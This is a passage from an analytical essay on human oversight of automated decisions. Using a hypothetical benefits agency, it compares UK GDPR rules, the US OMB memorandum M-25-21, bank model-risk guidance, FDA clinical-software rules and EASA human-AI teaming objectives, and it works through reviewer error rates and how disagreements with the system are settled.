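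Legally, four-second approval is solely automated decision-making, so the agency would owe applicants all the safeguards. But if the agency believes or claims that its reviewers are deciding, it probably won't provide those safeguards. The breach is also harder to discover, because applicants who don't know that software made the decision have less reason to ask for human intervention or complain to the regulator.

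The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, raised this problem in comments to the regulator. It feared that rules confined to decisions without meaningful human involvement would leave "a massive loophole", in which a person presses a button while the system makes every decision that matters. The wording of the UK test closes this loophole because pressing a button is not meaningful involvement, but applying the test in practice depends on someone finding out what the person did.

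The ICO found something close to EPIC's scenario in recruitment. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought their automated tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

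In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. A manager is trained to review everyone and can open every candidate's answers, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. Because the same manager using the same tool may be meaningfully involved in one candidate's result and not in another's, the agency cannot rely on a job description or a training certificate to establish whether a decision was solely automated.

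These findings cover employers and don't measure how often benefits agencies do the same. They do show that an organisation can believe its own claim, since the employers seem to have thought their managers were taking part. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Some organisations are open about automation. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

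Reviewers at a benefits agency might concentrate on refusals, which do obvious harm, and approve grants without examining them. The grants would then be solely automated decisions, and they are also significant. Few applicants would complain about being granted a benefit until the agency discovered a mistake and asked for the money back.

An agency that really involves people in its decisions may not owe applicants the Article 22C safeguards, but naming a reviewer does not end its obligations. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review in UK law both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is a compliance task in its own right. Many decisions outside the special rules still carry duties of human review and transparency, under wider data protection law or other rules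 for public bodies.

### The US federal memorandum

Federal agencies in the United States cannot remove their duties just by adding a reviewer. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set out those duties in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which covers federal executive agencies' own use of AI but not private companies, state benefits offices or national security systems. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant could not rely on it as she could on the UK GDPR.

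The main duties apply to high-impact AI. This means AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including people's rights, their safety and their access to important government services. AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal benefits, determining whether someone remains eligible or detecting benefit fraud. A federal version of the benefits agency would therefore start with its AI presumed high-impact.

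For a high-impact system, the agency must:

- test it before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it;
- monitor it for poor performance and harm;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
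- offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB is much less precise than the ICO about what a reviewer has to do. Operators need enough training to interpret the output and act on it, but nobody has to approve each decision before it takes effect. OMB's example is an automated safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, so it can't wait for a person's approval, although the agency must still decide how to oversee it. This flexibility makes sense for an emergency shutdown, but it also lets an agency decide whether "suitable" oversight of benefit refusals means reading every file or watching a dashboard.

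OMB requires agencies to test the system itself, but the UK rule on human involvement does not. An agency could involve a competent reviewer in all 1,000 decisions and satisfy Article 22A without learning that 50 recommendations were wrong. A serious test before deployment should reveal roughly that error rate. However, OMB sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could discover the errors and accept them.

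The words "principal basis" still give the agency an incentive to claim human review, though a weaker one. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The agency could therefore argue that its reviewers decide from the original documents and treat the recommendation as a minor input. This argument would be strong if true, but weak if the reviewers usually followed the recommendation without opening the documents.

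OMB makes the argument harder to use without disclosing it. It presumes that AI used for benefit decisions is high-impact, and an official who wants to rebut that presumption must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons, where the law allows. Articles 22A to 22D place no comparable duty on a British organisation to publish its conclusion that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

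An agency's Chief AI Officer may also waive a requirement if fulfilling it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB. Limited pilot programmes are exempt too, but agencies must still apply the minimum practices to them where practicable.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI for it. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, contacted 28 agencies, and Wilkinson reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some agencies had met the requirements, while others had reclassified systems or still had work to do. A few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

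FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy, for example, changed two systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the risk management duties. The new classification could be correct, since these are general tools that may well not be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But reclassifying the systems removed the threat of having to shut them down, just as completing the risk management work would have.

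### How the benefits agency would fare

The table applies four rules to three ways of running the agency. In the first, reviewers work out each case from the documents and can change the result. In the second, they approve every recommendation, spending four seconds on each. In the third, the system holds decisions overnight and sends out those that nobody has stopped, most of them unopened. The British rows assume the agency is in the United Kingdom, and the last row assumes it is a US federal agency.

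| Rule | Full review of each file | Four-second approval | Overnight hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A and 22C: ordinary personal data | Outside the rules on solely automated decisions | Lawful only with the safeguards | The same, for every decision that nobody examined |
| UK GDPR, Article 22B: special category data, such as health | Outside the restriction | Needs explicit consent, or a contract or law plus substantial public interest, as well as the safeguards | The same, for every decision that nobody examined |
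| UK law enforcement rule: adverse decisions in fraud cases | Outside the rule | Needs the safeguards, or a valid reason to withhold them and a meaningful reconsideration; stricter conditions for sensitive data | The same, for every adverse decision that nobody examined |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Presumed high-impact, unless the agency shows that the recommendation is not a principal basis | High-impact; the agency would struggle to call the oversight suitable | High-impact; the oversight could be suitable if reviewers can find and stop risky decisions |

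The rules differ most clearly on the overnight hold. In the United Kingdom, the agency would have to treat most of its decisions as solely automated, even if its reviewers were good at choosing which files to stop. Under the US memorandum, it could argue that selective review is suitable oversight, and its monitoring might support that argument. For example, if most of the 50 errors involved self-employed applicants, reviewers who focused on those files could catch more mistakes than reviewers who spent 4.2 minutes on each file.

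A British agency could still choose the overnight hold and provide the safeguards for the decisions that nobody examined. That would be lawful for ordinary data and might produce fewer wrong decisions than a hurried review of every file. But under Article 22C the agency would have to tell applicants that software had decided their cases. It could avoid this by having reviewers examine every file, even if they were tired.

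None of the four rules requires the software to check the reviewers, and neither does Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In the United Kingdom, though, such a check could help the agency show that a reviewer is meaningfully involved. For example, the software could prompt her to go back to a missing payslip, which would give her more of the relevant data before she decides.

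## Dividing the work of validation

A reviewer can notice a missing payslip, but some faults don't show up in any single file. Suppose the agency may refuse an application when the evidence of income is "insufficient", which is a judgment call. The system recommends refusing 60 of the 200 self-employed applicants each day on this ground, and 80 of the 800 others. Small traders often keep patchy accounts, so each refusal looks defensible to the reviewer who reads it. Only someone who compares the two rates, 30% and 10%, has reason to suspect that the system is harder on the self-employed.

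The agency therefore needs several people who check different things. "Validation" covers at least five checks: testing the system before use, independently challenging that testing, verifying each output, monitoring the system after release, and letting the affected person contest the decision. People carry out all five, so none is mutual validation, in which the system also checks people. Verification and monitoring are also human oversight, because assigned people do them while the system is in use.

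### What each check can find

Testing before use falls mainly to the developer, who can run the system thousands of times without affecting anyone. The developer needs past applications with known correct answers, and the freedom to alter them. A tester can submit the same application twice, once as an employee's and once as a self-employed person's, and see whether the recommendation changes. Unlike checks on real cases, testing can also show how the system behaves in situations that have not yet arisen, such as a payroll database going offline or a factory closure bringing in 5,000 applications in one day.

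The test itself can be wrong. Suppose the company scored its system against past decisions by agency staff, who had mistakenly counted a disability allowance as income. The system learned the same error from those decisions, so the test marks the error as correct, and repeating the test would not reveal it. An independent challenger might notice, because her job includes asking where the "correct" answers came from. She needs to know benefits law, have access to the test data, and lose nothing if the launch is delayed. Her check is the most likely to find mistakes that the developer has built into both the system and its test.

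The reviewer's job is to verify each output. She needs the original documents, enough time, and the authority to change the result. She can find facts peculiar to one case, such as a payslip that belongs to the applicant's brother. Testing would not reveal this, because the system read the payslip correctly. A lawyer does the same kind of check when she looks up every case that an AI tool has cited.

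An analyst who monitors the system after release needs its logs, the final decisions, and data on which groups applicants belong to. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of what people monitor across many decisions, over days or weeks. The analyst can also see changes over time. If the system's error rate rose from 5% to 8%, a reviewer with 100 files a day would see about eight errors a day instead of five. Even if she caught them all, she could easily attribute the increase to chance. But the analyst's figures only show where to look. Self-employed applicants may really have worse evidence, so someone still has to review a sample of their files.

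The applicant can find errors that appear in every official record. If an employer reports another person's wages under her number, the payroll, the application file and the system will all contain the same error. To contest the decision, she needs to know that the agency has made it and why, and to have access to someone who can reverse it. Since few people complain about a grant, appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals. An agency might receive few appeals because its system is accurate or because applicants don't know how to appeal.

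Work in medicine gives some support for involving the affected person earlier. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite work suggesting that patients who take part in a diagnosis can prompt doctors to engage more critically with AI outputs. The paper describes the patients' contribution as mainly psychological and does not treat it as able to ensure systematic oversight. A benefits applicant can probably contribute more, because she knows facts about her own case, such as who employs her.

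### Banking: independent validators and effective challenge

American bank supervisors have specified in detail who should build a model, who should challenge it and who should monitor it afterwards. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes two main sources of model risk. A model may have fundamental errors, or people may misuse a sound one.

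Under the 2011 guidance, developers build and test the model. Validators, generally staff who neither developed nor use the model and have no stake in the result, then examine it. Developers and users may do some of the validation work, but an independent party must critically review that work and add its own checks. Internal audit assesses whether the whole arrangement works.

The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. At the benefits agency, a validator whose bonus depends on launching in June would have the wrong incentive. A benefits lawyer who cannot follow a test report would lack competence for at least that part of the job. An analyst who understands the problem would still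 lack influence if nobody had to answer their memo.

Validation has three core elements in the 2011 guidance:

1. *Conceptual soundness.* Validators assess the model's design and the evidence for its methods. This is where someone should ask whether past staff decisions are a good measure of who qualifies.
2. *Ongoing monitoring.* They check that the bank still uses the model properly and that it still performs as intended when products, clients or market conditions change.
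3. *Outcomes analysis.* They compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, including in periods that the developers did not use to build it.

Outcomes analysis is harder for the benefits agency. A bank eventually learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. The agency has the same problem with everyone it refuses. If a refused applicant neither appeals nor reapplies, nothing in the records will show that she qualified. The agency would have to sample its refusals and have someone decide each case again from the documents, without seeing the recommendation.

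On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and describes the challengers in similar terms. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. Validation still generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation, sound practice is to tell the people involved about its limitations and to restrict its use or watch it more closely.

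The revision gives each bank much more discretion. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the revision lets the timing vary with the model and how often it changes. The supervisors expect the revised guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

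The new guidance also makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable because a separate validation department can approve a model without examining it properly. But judging the rigour of a review takes an examiner far longer than checking an organisation chart to see whether the validators report to the head of sales. A bank that drops its separate department therefore removes something that outsiders can easily check.

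The revised guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The supervisors call these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls for them. If the benefits agency were a bank, the guidance would cover a statistical model that estimated eligibility but not a chatbot that read the application and recommended a refusal, though the chatbot may well be harder to test. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the supervisors planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

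Banks often buy their models, as the agency does. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods as proprietary, but still expects the bank to validate the product or hire someone else to do it. The agency's validator could ask the company how it built and tested the system, then run several thousand of the agency's own past applications through it. That would give her a fair idea of how often the system goes wrong, even if she couldn't see the code.

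The banking guidance covers the other two checks in much less detail. It encourages users to understand a model's limitations, but it does not call for anyone to verify each output, and it gives borrowers no role. The 2026 version defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and it invites questions from "business managers affected by model outcomes". An applicant refused a mortgage is also affected by the outcome, but any right to dispute it comes from other rules.

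### Medicine: reviewing the basis for a recommendation

American rules on clinical software put far more weight on verifying each output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions has fallen outside the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

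1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations, and does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

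Gaube and colleagues' running example, a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it remains a device however carefully the radiologist checks its output. For software that meets the first three criteria, the fourth decides whether the device rules apply. Designing such software to support human review can therefore exempt it from those rules, whereas under the EU AI Act a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

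The FDA recommends meeting the fourth criterion by telling the clinician what the software is for, which patients it suits, and what information it needs. The clinician should also get a plain-language account of how the developer built the algorithm, what data it relied on, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests treatments for advanced kidney disease shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the clinical guideline and indicates whether any expected information is missing from the record.

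A similar screen would help the benefits agency. It could show that the system recommends refusal because monthly income is £140 above the limit, list the three payments that make up that income, and note that the system found no payslip for March. The reviewer could then check each step.

The FDA does not consider software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It connects this lack of time with automation bias, which can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software did not prompt them (an error of omission). The FDA considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support.

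The time frame can determine whether the FDA enforces device requirements against otherwise identical software. The FDA does not intend to enforce them against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, as long as it meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA still oversees it as a device. Similarly, software that recommends a care pathway can avoid this oversight if it is for chronic low back pain, but not if it is for acute back pain after an injury.

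According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but kept the overall approach of the 2022 version, and still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical. In the FDA's examples, a 24-hour prediction is too urgent and a 90-day one can be acceptable, which leaves developers unsure about software that predicts what will happen next week.

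A bigger gap is that people can be rushed even when their decisions are not urgent. In its favourable examples, the FDA assumes that the clinician will have "sufficient time and training". A doctor with 40 patients to see may not have enough time, even if none of their decisions is time-critical. At the agency, each reviewer has only 4.2 minutes per file, although no file is an emergency in the medical sense.

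Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the fourth criterion concerns what people are able to do, not what they actually do. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their design meets it. The clinician also depends on the developer for much of what she reviews. She can allow for a clinical study that had no patients over 80 if the software's description discloses this, but she has no way of finding out if the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the records. The exemption leaves her to check each recommendation without the FDA having scrutinised the device behind it.

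### Assigning the checks at the agency

The agency can borrow from banking guidance, which is strong on testing, challenge and monitoring, and from the clinical rule, which is strong on what a reviewer needs to see. The three layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe (real-time, systemic and compliance) can then help it decide who should hold each duty.

| Check | Who holds it | Layer | What that person can do about a fault |
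|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | The test lead at the software company | Systemic | Hold back the release until the developers correct it |
| Independent challenge | A validator at the agency, outside the benefits department | Systemic | Refuse approval, or limit it to certain kinds of application |
| Verification of each output | The reviewer | Real-time | Override the recommendation and report repeated errors to the analyst |
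| Monitoring after release | A performance analyst at the agency | Systemic | Suspend the system for an affected group and notify the company |
| Contest by the applicant | An appeals officer, who reports to a compliance officer | Compliance | The appeals officer reverses the decision; the compliance officer can insist on a correction to the system |

The first two checks fit the layers only loosely, because Gaube and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems already in use. But they count redesign and retraining as systemic oversight, so it makes sense to put the testing of each new version there. The appeals officer also fits awkwardly. Like a reviewer, she deals with single decisions, but usually after the applicant has gone without the money. She belongs in the compliance layer because of what the compliance officer does with her findings.

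The validator works for the agency rather than the company because the company wants to sell its system. She works outside the benefits department because that department wants to clear its backlog. A small agency may not be able to afford a separate person for every role, but some roles are safer to combine than others. The analyst could probably help with appeals, since both jobs involve looking for mistakes in past decisions. A reviewer should not hear an appeal against her own decision, and a validator who also monitors the system she approved has a reason to find that it is working well.

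The people in these roles also have to pass on what they find. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist corrects the report for one patient, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. At the agency, ten reviewers might each override two refusals of self-employed applicants a day. None of them would have much reason to raise the alarm, but an analyst who received all 20 reports would.

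### A duty nobody holds

Suppose the agency changes its application form in March to ask for monthly instead of weekly income. The web team treats this as a change to a form and doesn't tell the company. The system still processes the figure as weekly, so an applicant who earns £900 a month appears to earn £3,900.

Everyone in the table has done their job. The test lead tested the system with the old form, and the validator approved it on that basis. The analyst will see refusals rise, but she reports only once a quarter. Reviewers may override many of the refusals, but at 4.2 minutes a file they will let some stand. The agency never assigned anyone to retest the system whenever its inputs change.

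Both versions of the banking guidance treat changes in a bank's products, activities or clients as reasons to re-examine a model, even if the model has stayed the same. The agency could adopt the same rule and give one named person, perhaps the validator, the power to delay a new form until she has tested it. Naming two people may be worse than naming one, because it can become unclear which of them is responsible, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example.

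The gap is easier to miss when the company has built its product on another firm's general-purpose model. If that firm updates its model, the agency's system may behave differently even though neither the company nor the agency has changed it. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA discussion paper from August raises the possibility that medical device manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, so an agency that wants this monitoring now would have to require it in the contract.

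### A duty the reviewer cannot perform

The opposite fault is to give the reviewer a duty that only someone else could carry out. The agency might add a box to her screen: "I confirm that this recommendation is accurate and free from discrimination." She can check that the income figure matches the payslips, but she can't tell whether the system treats self-employed people fairly, because she sees one file at a time and has no access to the company's training data.

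Suppose the training data contained very few self-employed people, so the system scores their accounts too low. Of the 50 wrong recommendations a day, 20 are refusals of self-employed people who qualify but whose evidence looks weak enough to justify the refusal. The analyst can discover that the refusal rate is skewed, but only the company can trace the skew to the training data. If reviewers catch 24 of the other 30 errors, they find 80% of what they could reasonably find. Their manager, who counts all 50, sees a catch rate of 48% and sends them for more training.

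*Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) treats the authority to decide and accountability for the result as separate dimensions of an arrangement between people and AI. The framework is conceptual, and Engin acknowledges that nobody has yet validated it with long-term evidence from real deployments, but the distinction fits the reviewer's position well. She has authority over one decision and none over the model, but the box on her screen makes her answerable for both. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn that simply adding a person to a decision can create new gaps in responsibility.

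A fairer division would hold people responsible only for faults they have the information to find and the power to correct or have corrected. The reviewer's box could then read: "I have compared the income figures with the documents and checked that the stated reason applies." The analyst would answer for spotting the skew and the company for correcting its cause. This division would also reduce errors more, because even perfect reviewers would catch only six more of the 30 errors within their reach, whereas correcting the system could remove as many as 20.

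## Building the checks that the system makes on people

In all five checks in the agency's plan, people look for faults in the software. For mutual validation, the agency would also need software that checks its reviewers, but Pyae offers no design for it. The agency would have to decide what the software compares a reviewer's work with, when it interrupts her, and what happens if she disagrees.

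### From rejected forms to second readers

The simplest check is to block an entry. If a reviewer leaves the income box empty or types 1890 as a year of birth, the form won't let her continue. This works well for entries that can't be true but badly for ones that are only unusual, because a reviewer with 4.2 minutes per file will look for a way around the form. For example, someone who started a job last week has no payslip yet. If the form requires one, the reviewer may upload a blank page, leaving the agency with a false record instead of an incomplete one. It would be better to block impossible entries and let the reviewer explain unusual ones.

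A warning flags something that doesn't fit the evidence but lets the reviewer continue. If she types £9,000 a month for an applicant whose payroll record shows £900, the software can display both figures with a prompt to check them. It shouldn't label her figure as wrong, because the mistake might be in the payroll record, as it was for the applicant whose employer reported another person's wages under her number.

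The software can also ask the reviewer to confirm a decision before it goes out. A generic "Are you sure?" box probably achieves little, since a reviewer who clicks through 100 files a day will click through that too. A request specific to the case, such as selecting the document that supports a refusal, is harder to answer by habit.

The most demanding check is a second reader, a system that assesses the whole case separately and compares its result with the reviewer's. The agency already has software that could do this, since it recommends an outcome for every application, but the reviewer currently sees the recommendation before deciding. If the agency hid the recommendation until she had recorded her decision, it could use the same software to check her work. Each file would take longer because she would no longer start from a suggested answer, but the agency would get two judgments that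 had not influenced each other.

### Aviation guidance on human-AI teaming

Aviation has the clearest regulatory example of machine checks on people. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with design objectives for companies that want to use machine learning in safety-related systems. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. The team can cooperate, which means the system helps a person reach her own goal under a fixed division of tasks, or collaborate, which means the two share a goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they work. EASA wrote the objectives below for collaboration, such as that between a virtual co-pilot and the only human pilot in an aircraft.

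| Objective | What the system should be able to do, in EASA's words | Who or what makes the check |
|---|---|---|
| HF-04 | "request a cross-check validation from the end user" | The person checks the system |
| HF-05 | "identify a suboptimal strategy and propose through argumentation an improved solution" | The system checks the person |
| HF-07 | "detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation", then "alert and assist" | The system checks the person |
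| HF-08 | "propose alternative solutions and support its positions" | The person and the system compare solutions |

HF-04 applies when the system takes a decision that existing procedures require someone to validate. The system asks a person to check its decision, so this is human oversight. EASA bases HF-04 on the "two man rule" in current operations, under which a second person checks certain decisions or actions before they happen. The rule reduces errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing.

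HF-05 has the system check the person. It applies to complex situations in normal operations, where EASA is concerned that someone under a heavy workload can fixate on one solution. The system monitors the situation and the person's actions, and works out where those actions will lead. If its own solution differs, it proposes one or more alternatives and gives their consequences in practical terms, such as time, workload or miles flown. The person can see the reasons and accept or reject the proposal. A corollary calls for the ability to "process and act upon a proposal rejection", so the designer has to plan how the system will respond when a proposal is rejected.

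The benefits agency could borrow this format. A reviewer can check a prompt that reads "This refusal uses March income only; with April included, the average is £60 below the limit", but "Please reconsider this refusal" gives her nothing specific to check.

HF-07 is more ambitious. The system has to recognise that time is short, for instance from the phase of flight, how quickly the person is interacting with it, or stress in her voice. It then has to put her decision in context, find a better option, communicate it in a form that suits the moment, and leave her enough time to act. EASA adds that one can judge a decision only by the information available to the person who made it. This principle is also useful for judging reviewers, since a refusal can be wrong without being a poor decision if the payslip never reached the file.

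In its rules on clinical software, the FDA treats lack of time as a reason to doubt that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, whereas HF-07 calls for a fresh recommendation when time is short. A pilot with ten seconds left can't examine the system's reasoning, so she has to rely on earlier testing of the system. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies similar logic to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output for safety without that verification, the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk.

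HF-11 concerns misunderstandings between users and systems that talk to them. The system compares a person's reply and her use of the controls with what its message called for, and questions her intention if they don't match. The benefits agency could build something similar cheaply. If a reviewer writes "income within limit" in her notes and then selects "refuse", one of the two is probably a mistake, and the software can point out the contradiction without assessing the claim.

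Under HF-01, the system builds its own picture of the situation, which EASA calls a "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI. Under HF-03, the system and the person should have a shared awareness that reflects the person's, and the system should be able to change its own picture when the person requests it. This makes sense if a sensor has failed and the pilot knows it. But if the pilot is mistaken, her correction passes the mistake on to the system that ought to catch it. The agency would have the same problem if a reviewer changed an income figure and the checker read only the new figure. The agency should keep the original figure and compare the two.

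A checker can also fail without anyone noticing. EASA's HF-06 covers abnormal situations, in which a system should be able to detect whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. This matters for checks on people because the absence of a warning looks like approval. If the agency's link to the payroll database failed, reviewers would see fewer warnings than usual and might conclude that they were making fewer mistakes.

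### The status of the aviation objectives

These objectives are not law, and the 2024 concept paper presents them as a first usable set, not as definitive or detailed guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the consultation ran for three months and the proposal was meant to help prepare for future requirements on AI assistance and "AI-human teaming".

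EASA's summary of the proposal describes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the part of the EU AI Act containing Article 14. The summary doesn't mention requests for cross-checks, better strategies or poor decisions. Article 14 covers only people's ability to oversee AI, so there is no reason to assume that the duties in HF-05 and HF-07 will become binding.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds more AI techniques and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, places the rulemaking in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still described the 2025 notice as a proposal.

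Some developers are already building related cockpit software. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 submissions for its AI Olympics competition. One of them, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty while deciding. A tool like this could prevent a poor decision, but that is different from detecting one and telling the pilot.

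EASA justifies HF-05 and HF-07 with plausible reasoning about workload and haste. But a designer also needs to know how many poor decisions such a system would catch and how many good ones it would interrupt, and the objectives give no figures for either.

### Why reviewers dismiss warnings

A check can be accurate and still produce mostly false warnings. Suppose the agency's reviewers mistype the applicant's income in 10 of their 1,000 daily files. The payroll check catches nine of these errors. Because some payroll records are out of date, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 files, or about 50. Nine of the roughly 59 warnings, about 15%, are justified.

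Each of the ten reviewers therefore sees about six warnings a day, of which one is justified on average. After a few weeks, a reviewer may well stop reading them.

The agency can't tell from her dismissal rate whether she has. A perfect reviewer would dismiss the 50 false warnings and act on the nine justified ones, for a dismissal rate of 85%, compared with 100% for a reviewer who dismissed everything. A manager who saw 85% might send the perfect reviewer for retraining, even though the stale payroll data caused the false warnings. The agency would learn more by checking a sample of dismissed warnings to see how many were justified.

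It could also make the check less sensitive, which could lead to more corrected errors if reviewers acted on more of the warnings. Suppose the check ignored small differences and old payroll records, and this cut the false warnings from 50 to 10 a day but caused it to miss one more real error. Reviewers would then see a total of 18 warnings a day, eight of them justified. If they acted on half of the nine justified warnings when most warnings were false, and on seven of the eight once the warnings became more reliable, they would correct seven errors a day instead of four or five.

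### When the reviewer and the system disagree

A second reader raises a harder problem, since both sides have judged the whole case and someone has to decide between them. Assume that the system is wrong on 5% of cases and that a reviewer who judges without seeing its recommendation is wrong on 10%. Each application has only two possible outcomes, grant or refuse. If their errors are independent, then in 1,000 cases:

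- both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5;
- only the system is wrong on 50 − 5 = 45;
- only the reviewer is wrong on 100 − 5 = 95.

They disagree on 45 + 95 = 140 cases. Comparing their answers exposes all 140, but not the five other cases on which they make the same mistake.

How much the agency gains from this depends on how it settles disagreements between the reviewer and the system. If the reviewer always prevails, her 100 errors remain, twice as many as the system would make alone. If the system always prevails, its 50 errors remain and the reviewer has contributed nothing. If someone could settle every disagreement correctly, only five errors would remain.

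The reviewer's errors must also be independent of the system's. Suppose the reviewer still makes 100 errors, but now repeats 60% of the system's mistakes. She might have seen the system's recommendation first, or both might rely on the same misleading summary of the applicant's accounts.

| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Reviewer repeats 60% of the system's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 5 | 30 |
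| Disagreements | 140 | 90 |
| Reviewer right in a disagreement | 45 | 20 |
| System right in a disagreement | 95 | 70 |
| Errors left if the reviewer always prevails | 100 | 100 |
| Errors left if the system always prevails | 50 | 50 |
| Errors left if someone settles every disagreement correctly | 5 | 30 |

Thirty errors now go unnoticed instead of five, although neither the system nor the reviewer has become less accurate. Disagreements have also fallen from 140 to 90, which a manager could easily mistake for progress. The drop might mean that the reviewer is making fewer mistakes of her own, or that she has started to make the same mistakes as the system.

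Training the reviewer to be more accurate might not reduce the 30, because it might correct only the mistakes she makes alone. The agency has to remove whatever causes her and the system to err together. It can hide the system's recommendation until she has decided, and give her the original documents instead of the system's summary. It should also check whether both rely on the same faulty record, because hiding the recommendation would not fix an error in the payroll data.

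### Who should prevail

In practice nobody settles every disagreement correctly. Suppose the agency appoints an adjudicator, a second person who decides the disputed cases. If the system and the reviewer make errors independently, she has to be right in more than 95 of the 140 cases, or about 68%, to produce fewer errors than always following the system. At 90% accuracy she would get 14 wrong, and the five errors that nobody notices would bring the total to 19. If the reviewer repeats 60% of the system's errors, an equally accurate adjudicator would leave 39. She may do worse than this, because disputed files are likely to be harder than average.

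She also needs time. At ten minutes each, 140 disputes would take 23 hours and 20 minutes, a third of the 70 hours that the agency's ten reviewers work in a day. If that time came from the same team, the time for the first reading of each file would fall from 4.2 minutes to 2.8, and the reviewers' error rate might well rise above 10%.

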